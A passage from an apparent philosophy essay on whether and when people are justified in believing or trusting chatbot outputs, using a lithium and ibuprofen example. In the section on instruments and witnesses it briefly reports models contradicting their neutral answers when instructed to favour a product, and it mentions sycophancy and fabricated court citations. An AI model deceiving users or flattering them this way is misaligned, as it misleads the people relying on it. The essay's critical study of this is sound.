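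One corrupt exchange is enough to establish the charge, but a certified denial would have to rule out every exchange the question covers. A chatbot would therefore break the rule if it turned "no evidence of corruption" into "not corrupt".

Jülich also proves that a system can return a correctly certified yes or no for every case in its scope only if there is a method for deciding them all. Anyone could settle any case by running such a system and reading the certificate, so the system itself would be that method. Where no such method exists, designers who give up "Undetermined" have to issue some verdicts without certificates, treat missing proof as disproof, or exclude the hard cases. This is a reason to be suspicious of a system that always has an answer. A low rate of "Undetermined" is also ambiguous, because designers can achieve one by finding better records or by declaring difficult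 questions out of scope.

A certificate for the lithium sentence would be easy to provide. It could identify the approved leaflet and its date, and record that someone other than the model had checked that the leaflet names ibuprofen. For a rare combination of drugs, the system might have to answer "Undetermined" even if nineteen out of twenty of its similar warnings were right. Jülich would not let it avoid the rule by saying "It is likely that" if readers would treat that as a verdict. The rule seems too strict for a patient who has to choose a painkiller tonight. Heeding a false warning does her little harm if another painkiller is available, but missing a true one could poison her. A warning should therefore need less support than an assurance that the combination is safe. The rule suits accusations against named people better, because a false accusation does harm as soon as others believe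 it.

Jülich holds machines to a stricter standard than people because journalists and experts are usually identifiable and can answer for their claims afterwards, while a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. The Munich and Aachen rulings weaken this argument, since the courts did hold somebody responsible. But they also show that legal remedies are slow. The doctor in Aachen had to complain, wait for a refusal and go to court, and the order could not reach everyone who had already read the answer.

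Few readers would inspect a certificate themselves. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues in which signs such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer to a political question. Search Engine Journal mentions a Pew Research Center finding that when a Google search showed an AI summary, users clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time. The proposal can still work if auditors, journalists and the people a claim concerns check it, but somebody has to pay for the checks and make the system's owner respond.

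A system also has to identify which claim it is making before it can look up the right certificate. Jülich leaves that problem unsolved for free-flowing text and suggests using templates for now. An insinuation could get past the check if the system failed to identify it as a claim. Answering "Undetermined" can also cause problems. It gives no guidance to staff at a benefits office who must decide an application by a legal deadline, and if a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined" about a politician, the politician may come to look guilty.

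Even a valid certificate supplies only grounds for what the system says. If the congressional committee were corrupt, its report might still meet the declared standard, and the system would repeat a false finding with a valid certificate. A citizen could also accept the committee's finding but ask why the threshold is 500,000 dollars and not 50,000. Jülich thinks the institution that set the threshold has to answer that question, because the machine can't.

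## What justifies believing a model's output

A patient may have a good reason to believe a chatbot's sentence about lithium even if she finds nobody who takes responsibility for it. Philosophers of testimony disagree about what that reason could be. On some theories, it has to come from what she already knows about the source. On others, she may believe what she reads unless something counts against it. On a third kind of theory, she may believe it because a speaker has assured her that it is true.

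### Evidence about the source

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. This view is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to ordinary evidence from perception, memory and inference. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) states it as two conditions. The hearer must have reasons other than testimony for thinking the speaker reliable, and no further evidence that what the speaker said is false or improbable.

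Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern reductionist, holds that a hearer should always assess whether the particular speaker is trustworthy, and that presuming she is trustworthy is gullible. A speaker is trustworthy on a given occasion if she is sincere and competent on the subject. The hearer judges this by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said it. If a friend reports seeing a flying saucer, she may be joking, confused or right, and only the last explanation supports believing her.

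In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that readers can't assess a language model the way they assess a person. They can't ask whether it has a motive to lie, and it has no facial expression or tone of voice. It also answers almost every question, whereas a person who sometimes admits ignorance gives listeners some reason to believe her when she does answer.

These difficulties are real but don't seem decisive. A package leaflet has no tone of voice either, and readers can still be justified in believing it. The SimpleQA results showed that some models now decline to answer many hard questions. We can also explain the output without mentioning sincerity. If the best explanation of the lithium sentence is that the medical literature agrees on the point and the developers rewarded correct answers about drugs, the sentence is probably true.

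DuVall's other findings support this reply. DuVall thinks a language model can meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including a good track record, consistency and the ability to distinguish similar cases. A reductionist could count any of these as a positive reason to believe the model's output. DuVall acknowledges the tension between calling a model a credible expert and denying that it is a credible ordinary testifier, and suggests that the companies' financial motives may help explain this tension. Those motives give more reason to doubt a chatbot's advice on which painkiller to buy than to doubt what it says about lithium.

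The patient's bigger problem is getting enough evidence. Suppose she checks 20 of a chatbot's answers about medicines against leaflets and finds no mistakes. A chatbot that was right only 90% of the time would still pass this test about one time in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is roughly 0.12. Researchers have run much larger tests, but she knows their results only from reading about them, which is more testimony.

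The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised a similar objection to Hume. Nobody has personally compared more than a tiny fraction of human reports with the facts, so the "experience" that supposedly supports testimony consists largely of what other people have said. Chatbots add a further problem, because even a lifetime of hearing true statements from people would not be direct evidence about a program released last month.

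### A default right to believe

Anti-reductionists hold that testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception or memory. A hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a defeater. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that nature has given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe one another. DuVall discusses a more recent argument by Christopher Insole. People learn from testimony, Insole argues, but usually can't independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to believe speakers without that confirmation.

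Whether this right covers a chatbot depends on what supports it. Reid appealed to an innate human tendency to tell the truth, which a chatbot lacks. Coady argued that a community whose reports never matched the facts could not have a language, because nobody could learn what its words meant. This limits how often a community's reports can be false, but it doesn't limit a chatbot, because other speakers maintain the meanings of the words it uses, and readers could understand its outputs even if all of them were false.

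Tyler Burge's argument in *Content Preservation* (1993) is easier to extend to language models. Burge held that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and is intelligible to her, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, which is in turn a sign of truth. In 1998 he argued that mathematicians can have a similar entitlement to rely on a computer's proof. A chatbot's sentence about lithium is intelligible, and it derives from the writing of rational people. But a model's false sentences are as intelligible as its true ones, so intelligibility is weaker evidence of truth than it was in 1993.

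Even if chatbots don't make assertions, people might still have a default right to believe their outputs. Almotahari points out that reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what hearers need to be justified in believing what they are told, not about what speakers must be able to do. An anti-reductionist who wants to exclude chatbots must therefore argue that the default right applies only to assertions.

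People have not always extended the default right to everyone. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, recalls Steven Shapin's history of science in seventeenth-century England, where investigators relied on the word of gentlemen because they thought gentlemen, unlike merchants or labourers, were under no economic pressure to lie. This was unfair to honest labourers, but the concern about economic pressure applies naturally to a company that earns money from its chatbot.

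Petruzella argues that users have already given chatbots a witness's standing by relying on them. People trust a chatbot more or less depending on the subject and its track record, and Petruzella takes this to be adjusting a witness's credibility rather than starting to treat the output as mere data. But people adjust their trust in instruments in the same way. A cook who has found that her thermometer reads badly at high temperatures may rely on it for roasting meat but not for making caramel, and this doesn't give the thermometer a witness's default standing.

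Even if the default right extends to chatbots, many anti-reductionists add that hearers must stay alert for signs of trouble. DuVall doubts that readers can do this with a language model. They can't notice a shifty look, and remembering that the model picks tokens by probability may itself be a defeater. But a description of a mechanism is a defeater only if it gives a reason to expect errors. A description of the pharmacist's neurons would not mention truth either. The patient should worry about evidence of poor results, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests.

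Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how much alertness could achieve. In a 2023 talk that Iizuka cites, Adam Carter defended anti-reductionism about ChatGPT on the grounds that users can filter what it tells them. Let a be the share of a chatbot's answers that are true, and let b be the chance that a reader correctly recognises a given answer as true or false. If she believes only what passes her filter, the chance that one of her beliefs is true is

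ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 60% of a chatbot's answers are true, and a user accepts 90% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, then out of 100 answers she believes 54 true ones and 4 false ones. So 54 of her 58 beliefs are true, or 93%, compared with 60% of the chatbot's answers. If she accepts only 60% of the true answers and rejects only 60% of the false ones, she believes 36 true answers and 16 false ones, and 69% of her beliefs are true.

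The second case may be closer to the truth for many subjects. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's usual explanations were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Iizuka doesn't treat the calculation as proof that filtering works. Chatbots may not show signs of error as people do, so readers who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs.

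### Reliability and guarantees

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the view its classic statement in 1979. The believer doesn't have to prove that the process is reliable, or even think about it. A child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Similarly, if chatbots of this kind are reliable about common drug interactions, the patient can be justified in believing the lithium sentence even if she has never checked their reliability.

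Whether reliabilism counts a belief as justified depends on how one describes the process that produced it. "Believing chatbots", "believing this chatbot about common drug interactions" and "believing this chatbot after asking a leading question" can all describe what the same patient does, and each may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects reliabilism about human testimony too. It is more troublesome with chatbots because a small change in a question's wording can affect how reliable the answer is, and users often can't tell which changes do.

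Internalists object that reliability is not enough, because a person's justification must be something she can become aware of by reflecting. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones. It defends the internalist standards as the hallmark of human knowledge. This argument concerns what a chatbot knows, so an internalist could still accept that the patient knows that the lithium sentence is true, if the patient has good reasons of her own for thinking the chatbot reliable.

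DuVall gives an example against basing trust on reliability alone. Two laboratories make equally accurate predictions, one by careful research and the other by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. It seems wrong to trust them equally. But reliabilists use "reliability" to mean a tendency to get things right, and a random toy that has been right so far has only been lucky, so there is no reason to expect it to stay right. If somebody discovered a hidden mechanism that made the toy's answers depend on the facts, it would be much less clear that relying on it was a mistake.

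Jennifer Lackey combines the views. She requires reliable testimony, a hearer with some positive reasons for accepting it and no undefeated defeaters, and surroundings suitable for receiving reliable testimony. In her example for the last condition, a visitor to a town of liars asks where he is and gets a true answer only because he happens to ask the one honest man. DuVall argues that chatbots fail this condition because studies have found them unreliable on many topics. That seems too broad. A chatbot's errors about obscure court cases don't undermine its answers about lithium, just as a pharmacist's ignorance of case law doesn't undermine hers. The relevant danger is that the patient could easily have got a false answer to this question, for example by wording it differently or opening another app.

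Defenders of the assurance view think all of this misses what is special about being told something. Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone that p takes responsibility for the truth of p and offers that responsibility as a reason to believe it. Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. Álvarez and Espinosa define the assurance view as the claim that the hearer's justification comes from this relationship between speaker and hearer, and that the speaker's assurance is not evidence. On this view, a patient who treats her pharmacist's words only as a sign of what is probably true has failed to take the pharmacist's word for it.

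If a chatbot cannot take responsibility, it cannot give an assurance. The company behind it might give one, but a general promise of quality is not an assurance about ibuprofen, and the company partly withdraws even that promise when it warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady reach a similar conclusion from the testimony gap.

A well-known objection to the assurance view concerns eavesdroppers. Suppose another customer overhears the pharmacist warn the patient that ibuprofen raises lithium levels. The pharmacist has promised the eavesdropper nothing, yet the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason as the patient to believe the warning. Defenders can reply that only the patient has the right to complain if the warning is false. That right matters, but it is not a reason to think the warning is true. Like the eavesdropper, a chatbot's user may have some reason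 to believe what she reads even though nobody is answerable to her if it is false.

| Theory | Is the patient justified in believing the chatbot about lithium? |
|---|---|
| Reductionism | Yes, if she has enough independent evidence that it is reliable on such questions |
| Anti-reductionism | Yes, if the default right extends to chatbots and she has no defeater |
| Reliabilism | Yes, if believing it on such questions usually leads to true beliefs |
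| Assurance view | Not on the chatbot's word, though a person or company could vouch for the sentence |

So the theories often agree on the lithium sentence, but for different reasons, and they disagree on other cases. Someone who believes a new chatbot that happens to be reliable the first time she uses it may be justified according to reliabilists but not reductionists.

### An instrument, a witness or something else

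Philosophers also disagree about what kind of belief the patient ends up with. One candidate is an instrument-based belief, which she forms by relying on an instrument's reading, as when she looks at a thermometer. Ernest Sosa holds that such a belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as past success or someone's recommendation. People need no such basis for trusting their own eyes. If the patient's belief is instrument-based, she isn't entitled to believe the chatbot by default, and the conditions for believing it are close to those the reductionist sets.

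Freiman thinks the category of instruments fits chatbots badly, because accounts of instruments deal with signs such as a needle or a green light, whereas chatbots produce sentences. This difference alone doesn't seem very important. A thermometer that read out "It is 26 degrees" would still be an instrument. A better reason for a separate category is that a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so no single check of its accuracy shows whether its next answer will be accurate.

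A testimony-based belief comes from relying on a speaker's word. Freiman identifies three assumptions that exclude machines from standard accounts of testimony: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". A talk abstract from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applies the term to Siri and ChatGPT, which carry out their makers' purposes by imitating acts of communication. On Fricker's view, a passenger who learns that the station's announcer is a machine still has her reasons for believing what it announces.

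Several philosophers have proposed intermediate categories, such as Freiman and Boaz Miller's "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that resemble testimony without fully being it. Álvarez and Espinosa think this term concedes too much, because testimony is a human institution that depends on social norms and sanctions, and a model only processes information. Weng Hong thinks the term is unnecessary, because philosophers can accept AI testimony without it (*How is "AI testimony" possible?*, 2026).

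One of Álvarez and Espinosa's arguments comes from Bernard Williams. A person can say the opposite of what she believes without malfunctioning, but a machine that did so would be broken. So a machine can't be insincere, and its true statements aren't honest either. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 1973, because a model can contradict itself in this way when no part of it has failed. If its instructions favour a painkiller, for example, it can contradict the answer it gives when asked neutrally. Models often contradicted their neutral answers in tests by Ren and colleagues. Billy Wheeler, whose work Iizuka describes, thinks the ability to deceive or withhold information is what distinguishes a testifier. Iizuka doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT had this ability. The later tests by Ren and colleagues make that doubt harder to sustain, though whether a model that follows such instructions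 is deceiving anyone is still disputed.

In 2023 Freiman proposed a third category, technology-based belief, in which the source is non-human, as with an instrument reading, but the content comes in sentences, as with testimony. Iizuka objects that Freiman said little about when such beliefs are justified, which is usually what sorting beliefs by source is meant to explain.

Freiman's later concept of "AI-testimony" is more detailed and has three conditions:

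1. The output states a proposition, or the reader can infer one from it.
2. An AI generates the content and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The person receiving it experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a human being.

A chatbot's answer about lithium meets all three conditions. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not, because a person composed it in advance. A text message from the user's brother that a phone reads aloud does not either, because the brother wrote it. The third condition can be met to different degrees. For example, an answer spoken in a calm human voice is more like human testimony than a line of text is.

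The second condition can exclude cases that should count as AI-testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. Her professor recognises that a model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The student chose which essay to submit, so a human was directly involved and the essay may not count as AI-testimony.

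Another problem with Freiman's formal definition is that it does not require the output to be reliable or the person to have any reason to believe it. Under the definition, a person obtains knowledge that p by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and p is true. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a rare drug, and it picks "raises" over "lowers" at random and happens to be right. The conditions hold, but few philosophers would say that the patient knows. The definition describes a kind of source, and one of the theories of justification still has to explain when that source gives knowledge.

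### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by how the reader treats the output rather than by what produced it. A reader regards the source as a testifier if she reads "p" and believes p, taking the source to be trying to tell the truth. She regards it as an instrument if she uses the output to form some other belief.

People sometimes treat each other's words as instrument readings. In a famous and possibly invented story, a shoeshine boy gave the investor Joseph Kennedy stock tips shortly before the crash of 1929. Kennedy didn't believe the tips, but he concluded that if even shoeshine boys were buying shares, prices would soon fall, and he sold his own.

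Iizuka uses translation as the example for chatbots. ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism", and it translated "defeat", as in defeating a justification, with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A philosopher who knows about these errors can correct them and end up with a good translation. She needs the chatbot's errors to be stable more than she needs its output to be true. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to someone who knows that it is, unlike one whose error keeps changing. Users can also probe a chatbot repeatedly and share what they learn, which would be rude and impractical with a person.

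This captures something that the other categories miss. However, stability can end overnight when a company replaces the model, and corrections that suited the old model may then introduce mistakes. The classification also conflates what the reader believes with why she believes it. A patient may take the lithium sentence at face value only because she has seen the chatbot do well in tests, in which case she still treats the chatbot much as she would treat a thermometer.

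### Modelling a chatbot as a testifier

Bell doubts that new categories help much, since calling a chatbot's answer "AI-testimony" does not help a patient decide when to believe it. Bell proposes instead that when a question concerns the role chatbots play, philosophers should treat them as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are testifiers. Engineers do something similar when they study a small model of a bridge to learn about the real one.

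Bell takes the conditions for a good model from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. Suppose certain features of human experts make it reasonable to rely on them. If chatbots have similar features, and no known difference would stop those features from making reliance reasonable, it is probably reasonable to rely on chatbots too. A patient whose two chatbots disagree about a painkiller could therefore start with what Goldman recommended to a layperson whose experts disagree. She would look at their track records, their interests and biases, and what other experts think.

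Bell's main illustration is an argument by Amber Ross about AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. The philosopher John Hardwig had proposed minimal conditions for deferring to an expert: the layperson has not done the reasoning herself, cannot do it, and cannot assess the evidence. Ross adapts these to AI, arguing that people should defer to an opaque system only if neither humans nor more transparent systems have done the task on the scale required, transparent systems could not in practice do it, and nobody could explain the opaque system in the time available. By these conditions, the lithium question is a poor case for deferring to a chatbot, because an ordinary interaction database can answer it.

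The approach can be adjusted. Bell suggests studying a medical chatbot with a flat manner by imagining a doctor who lacks normal emotional responses. One could also imagine a pharmacist who tends to agree with her customers, or two experts whose agreement counts for less because they learned everything from the same textbooks. Bell admits that the approach helps less directly with questions about how a model is built, such as how much difference a search tool or a particular kind of training makes.

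The main difficulty with modelling a chatbot as a testifier is deciding which of its differences from a human expert matter. Bell holds that deferring to an expert does not depend on her having intentions or being able to enter into relations of trust. A reliabilist can agree, but a defender of the assurance view can't, because on that view the expert's assurance is what justifies believing her. Even a reliabilist may hesitate if pharmacists are careful partly because they could lose their licences, since the patient would then need some other reason to expect care from a chatbot's makers. The comparison is a good way to find such questions, but answering them requires a theory of why testimony justifies belief.

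### Whether a source can give knowledge it lacks

Lackey's cases suggest that a speaker can pass on knowledge she does not have. There is a more general principle behind the opposite view, called counter-closure. In its original form it concerns a single person's reasoning:

If someone knows that p entails q, believes q solely because she competently deduced it from p, and knows q, then she knows p.

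According to counter-closure, deduction gives someone knowledge of a conclusion only if they know the premises. In an example by Edmund Gettier, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it. Counter-closure explains this, because Smith deduced his conclusion from the premise that Jones would get the job, which he didn't know.

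Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines whether counter-closure principles prevent AI from giving people knowledge or understanding. For testimony, the principle would be that a hearer knows p solely on a source's word only if the source knows p. A chatbot that knows nothing could not then give a patient knowledge, however accurate it was.

There are counterexamples to the original principle. The philosopher Ted Warfield imagines looking at his watch, which reads 2:58, and concluding that he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is actually 2:56, so he has reasoned from a falsehood, yet he surely knows that he isn't late. A chatbot could put a patient in the same position by telling her that ibuprofen raises lithium levels by exactly 30% in everyone, which is false because the effect varies between people. If she deduces that ibuprofen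 can raise her own level, she seems to know this.

Defenders reply that such people have knowledge despite the falsehood, not because of it. Warfield also has good evidence that it is about three o'clock, and his knowledge rests on that. The patient may likewise have evidence that ibuprofen raises lithium levels to some extent. But this reply is harder to apply if she has read only the exact figure.

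Federico Luzzi, who named the principle in *Counter-Closure* (2010), gave another counterexample and considered five ways to resist it. He found three of them problematic. The other two could preserve counter-closure, but each has a drawback. One relies on intuitions that not everybody shares, and leaves a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, though none of the usual reasons explains why. The other requires philosophers to change their minds about a well-known case in which a driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Most philosophers think the driver doesn't know it is a barn.

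Even if the original principle is true, it is not a problem for everyone who learns from a chatbot. Suppose the patient reasons that this chatbot is nearly always right about common drug interactions and that it has returned the lithium sentence, so the sentence is probably true. Her premises are about the chatbot, and she can know them whether or not the chatbot knows anything, just as we can learn the temperature from a thermometer that knows nothing. Only the version for testimony is a problem, and only for a patient who relies on the chatbot's word alone.

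That version faces counterexamples besides Lackey's. Peter Graham, whose case Iizuka retells, describes an alien called Alan who comes from a planet where all the colour words are reversed. Alan unknowingly wears lenses that also reverse the colours he sees. The sky looks to him as yellow things look to us, and he calls that colour "blue". When he tells people that the sky is blue, it seems they can learn this from him, although he does not believe it himself.

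Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, offers a counterexample even to the weaker view that somebody in the chain must have a source of knowledge other than testimony. The counterexample draws on the idea that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false. If Horvath is right, knowledge from testimony depends on whether the process keeps errors out, not on whether anyone along the way had the knowledge first.

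Reynolds argues that a model trained on text inherits products of testimony but not a testifier's standing, and predicts that it will preserve general patterns better than who made a claim, where it came from, how it was worded, or what has since counted against it. So a model may retain the common knowledge that ibuprofen raises lithium levels but not the fact that a journal retracted one of the studies. Álvarez and Espinosa describe the inheritance view of testimony, on which a speaker passes on her evidence along with her claim. On this view, a chatbot that has lost the sources would have little evidence to pass on.

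People may be able to gain understanding from a source that lacks it more easily than these principles suggest. If the chatbot explains that ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove less lithium, the patient can work out for herself why a person with weak kidneys should be especially careful. She could do the same with a printed textbook, which also lacks understanding.

### If the label is refused

Whether a chatbot's answers count as testimony mainly affects what a reader needs to be justified in believing them, not how accurate they are. If readers have a default right to believe only testimony, and the answers aren't testimony, she needs a positive reason to think the chatbot reliable on her subject. If she has one, she can go on using it as before. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got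 the correct diagnosis. She could find the answer useful without treating it as testimony, because it gave her a possibility to investigate. Even a source that is often wrong can be worth consulting for that purpose.

The label matters more when people pass answers on. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* points out that people have to take much of what they hear from one another as assertions, because most of it is hard to check. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph without labelling it invites readers to take it as an assertion too, though it may not deserve that treatment.

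Whether a chatbot counts as a testifier also affects what people owe it. A doctor who ignores what a patient says about her own pain may wrong her as well as make a mistake. If chatbots are not testifiers, someone who ignores a chatbot's answer may make a mistake but wrongs nobody. Iizuka similarly notes that treating a person's words as mere data can be disrespectful, but that current chatbots don't seem to be owed that respect.

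Courts have a practical reason to care, because a witness takes an oath and the other side can cross-examine her. Faegre Drinker's *ChatGPT As Your New Testifying Expert* (2025) discusses Rule 707, a proposed American rule for machine-generated evidence. A court would apply its tests for experts if a party offered such evidence without an expert witness and the evidence would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. These tests include whether the conclusions rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A judge could therefore hold a model's output to an expert's standard without deciding that the model is a witness, which is close to what Bell recommends to philosophers.

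## Trusting a source and relying on it

A patient who puts the ibuprofen back on the shelf because of a chatbot's answer relies on the chatbot, but she may not trust it. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. By contrast, a pharmacist who promises to check every new prescription for interactions with a patient's lithium, and then doesn't bother, betrays her trust.

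Baier holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will, not just on their habits, fears or interests. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They trust him if they also count on him not to want them harmed. Trust makes a person vulnerable because she puts something she cares about in someone else's power and usually leaves them some choice in how to look after it.

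Many philosophers have since replaced good will with something else, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes several alternatives. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. Karen Jones holds that when someone counts on a trustworthy person, she treats that as a reason to do what they expect. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it.

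A chatbot may produce a more careful answer when the patient writes that she takes lithium and is about to take a painkiller. This resembles the responsiveness Jones describes, but an online interaction checker also returns a warning when someone enters both drugs, and nobody thinks it does so because that person is relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions it needs do not exist. If a chatbot has no good will and makes no commitments, trusting it in any of these senses is a mistake of this kind. Trusting a pharmacist who earns a commission on ibuprofen may be unwise, but it at least makes sense. So does trusting the company behind the chatbot, which is in much the same position as Baier's shopkeeper.

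### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen argues that there is another form of trust, which people can have towards objects. To trust something in this sense is to stop asking whether it will do its job. An experienced climber who trusts her rope thinks about the climb, while a beginner may rely on the same rope without trusting it and worry about it the whole time.

Someone who trusts a source on a subject is disposed to accept its claims on that subject immediately and to resist reconsidering whether she should. Strong enough evidence can still change her mind, and she can also have general doubts. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies the failings of human memory, including her own, but never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a user may say that chatbots make things up and still act on every answer she gets. A survey that asks people whether they trust chatbots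 could miss this kind of trust, because it shows in what they do.

Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and quotes people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake. They still had to rely on the ground, so they must have lost something other than reliance. Nguyen thinks people treat the things they trust almost as parts of themselves, so a failure feels like a failure of their own memory or hands. Sanford Goldberg suggests instead that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really blaming its maker. That may be true of many phones and chatbots, but it doesn't explain the earthquake case, because the ground has no maker.

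People can trust a chatbot in Nguyen's sense whether or not it has a mind, but it is harder to say whether they should. Nobody has time to question everything. Nguyen gives the example of a couple who keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. The arrangement works because neither of them checks the list, but this also means that any error in the list affects what they buy. Nguyen calls people gullible if they are too quick to give something this kind of access to their thinking.

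People usually limit their trust to a subject, so they trust a doctor about medicine but not about jazz. A chatbot answers questions about recipes and drug interactions in the same window and the same tone, so someone used to not questioning it about recipes, where errors do little harm, can easily make the mistake of not questioning it about drugs.

### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that people should not trust generative AI as a source of information, either as they trust a person or as they trust an object. To deserve the trust we give to persons, an informant must at least say what she believes to be true. In an example Pritchard takes from Lackey, a creationist schoolteacher's pupils can rely on her lessons about evolution, but they would feel betrayed if they found out that she believed none of what she taught. According to Pritchard,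 generative AI does not understand its outputs, so it cannot believe them and is not even a candidate for this kind of trust.

That argument depends on the disputed question of whether models have beliefs. Pritchard's other argument does not, and it applies to trust in objects too:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if it could not easily be wrong.
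3. Knowledge also requires that the way someone formed her belief could not easily have led to a false one.
4. Generative AI could easily be wrong, even if it is right in a very high proportion of cases.
5. So generative AI is not a trustworthy source.
6. So nobody can gain knowledge by believing something solely because generative AI produced it.

The second premise is the safety condition that Lackey also places on a speaker's words. Pritchard supports it with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. No sensible person would trust it, but the 1% chance of death is enough to explain why. Someone who made 100 jumps with it would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Pritchard adds that skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make failure less easy, but a reserve also makes failure less probable. If each parachute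 independently fails 1% of the time, both will fail on only one jump in 10,000.

Williamson's lottery example separates safety from probability more clearly. Pritchard explains that someone can't know her ticket has lost from the long odds alone, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She can find out by reading the result in a respected newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally print mistakes, because the paper takes care to get the result right.

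A reliabilist who cares only about how often a method yields true beliefs will reject the third premise, but then has trouble explaining why the ticket holder doesn't know. A reliabilist does better to accept that knowledge requires safety and reject the fourth premise. *Believing on Trust* offers a reliabilist account of how trust can give people knowledge, and such an account can require that the method would also have worked in similar circumstances. The lithium sentence plausibly meets that requirement, because the fact is so well documented that a good model would probably have given the same answer if the patient had worded her question differently. A guess at a stranger's birthday does not meet it. Both are outputs of generative AI, but the risk of error in the birthday guess doesn't make the lithium sentence unsafe.

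They therefore differ only on the fourth premise, which may be true for some questions and false for others. Pritchard's main evidence for it is hallucination. When users point out a false answer, chatbots usually withdraw it at once, which Pritchard takes as a sign that they were neither confused nor lying but indifferent to the truth. This evidence is weak, because ChatGPT did not withdraw the invented court decisions when one of the American lawyers asked whether they were real, and chatbots often withdraw correct answers too. Pritchard has better evidence from image recognition, where an AI system can describe one picture correctly and get another badly wrong even though the two look identical to people. If equally trivial changes in wording could reverse a chatbot's answer about lithium, that answer would be unsafe as well.

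Chance in generating text can also make an answer unsafe. In the invented example where a model gives "lower" a probability of 2%, a slightly different random draw would have led it to tell the patient the opposite of the truth, which is uncomfortably close to a lottery. Researchers could test for this by asking a model the same question many times in different wordings. If it gave no false answer in 1,000 attempts, its error rate would probably be below 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test only about one time in twenty. But an error rate alone can't show whether an answer is safe, because even a trustworthy newspaper may misprint lottery results more often than any given ticket wins. It also matters whether something, such as a search of current leaflets, helps keep errors out.

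Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its outputs, and that developers might one day make AI safe enough to trust as an object.

### Credibility in place of trustworthiness

In *Credible LLMs*, a talk on research in progress, Löschke (2025) agrees that a language model has no good will but thinks we should ask more of an adviser than reliability. A hiker who has to get down a mountain before dark may rely on an old rope because she has no other. The rope gives her no reason to go down, whereas an adviser gives people reasons to think or do something.

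Löschke distinguishes trustworthy advisers, who are concerned with a person's good, from credible ones, who are concerned with the truth about their subject. A good friend may consider someone's whole life before telling her to take a job. During the pandemic, a credible virologist could say how many more people would probably die without a lockdown, but politicians also had to consider what closing schools would do to children. Löschke thinks people should often want a language model to be like the virologist, supplying evidence and leaving the decision to them.

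Löschke thinks models cannot care about truth, so he proposes three standards that developers could build into them. A credible model does not push the user towards a particular decision, does not just tell her what she wants to hear, and makes clear where its competence ends. The standard against flattery is the easiest to apply, since researchers already test whether models change correct answers to suit users. The standard against pushing is harder to apply, because an urgent tone is appropriate when the facts are urgent. If a patient writes that she has just taken ibuprofen with her lithium and her hands are trembling, an adviser who calmly lists considerations on both sides would serve her badly. The standard should therefore probably forbid only pressure that the evidence does not justify.

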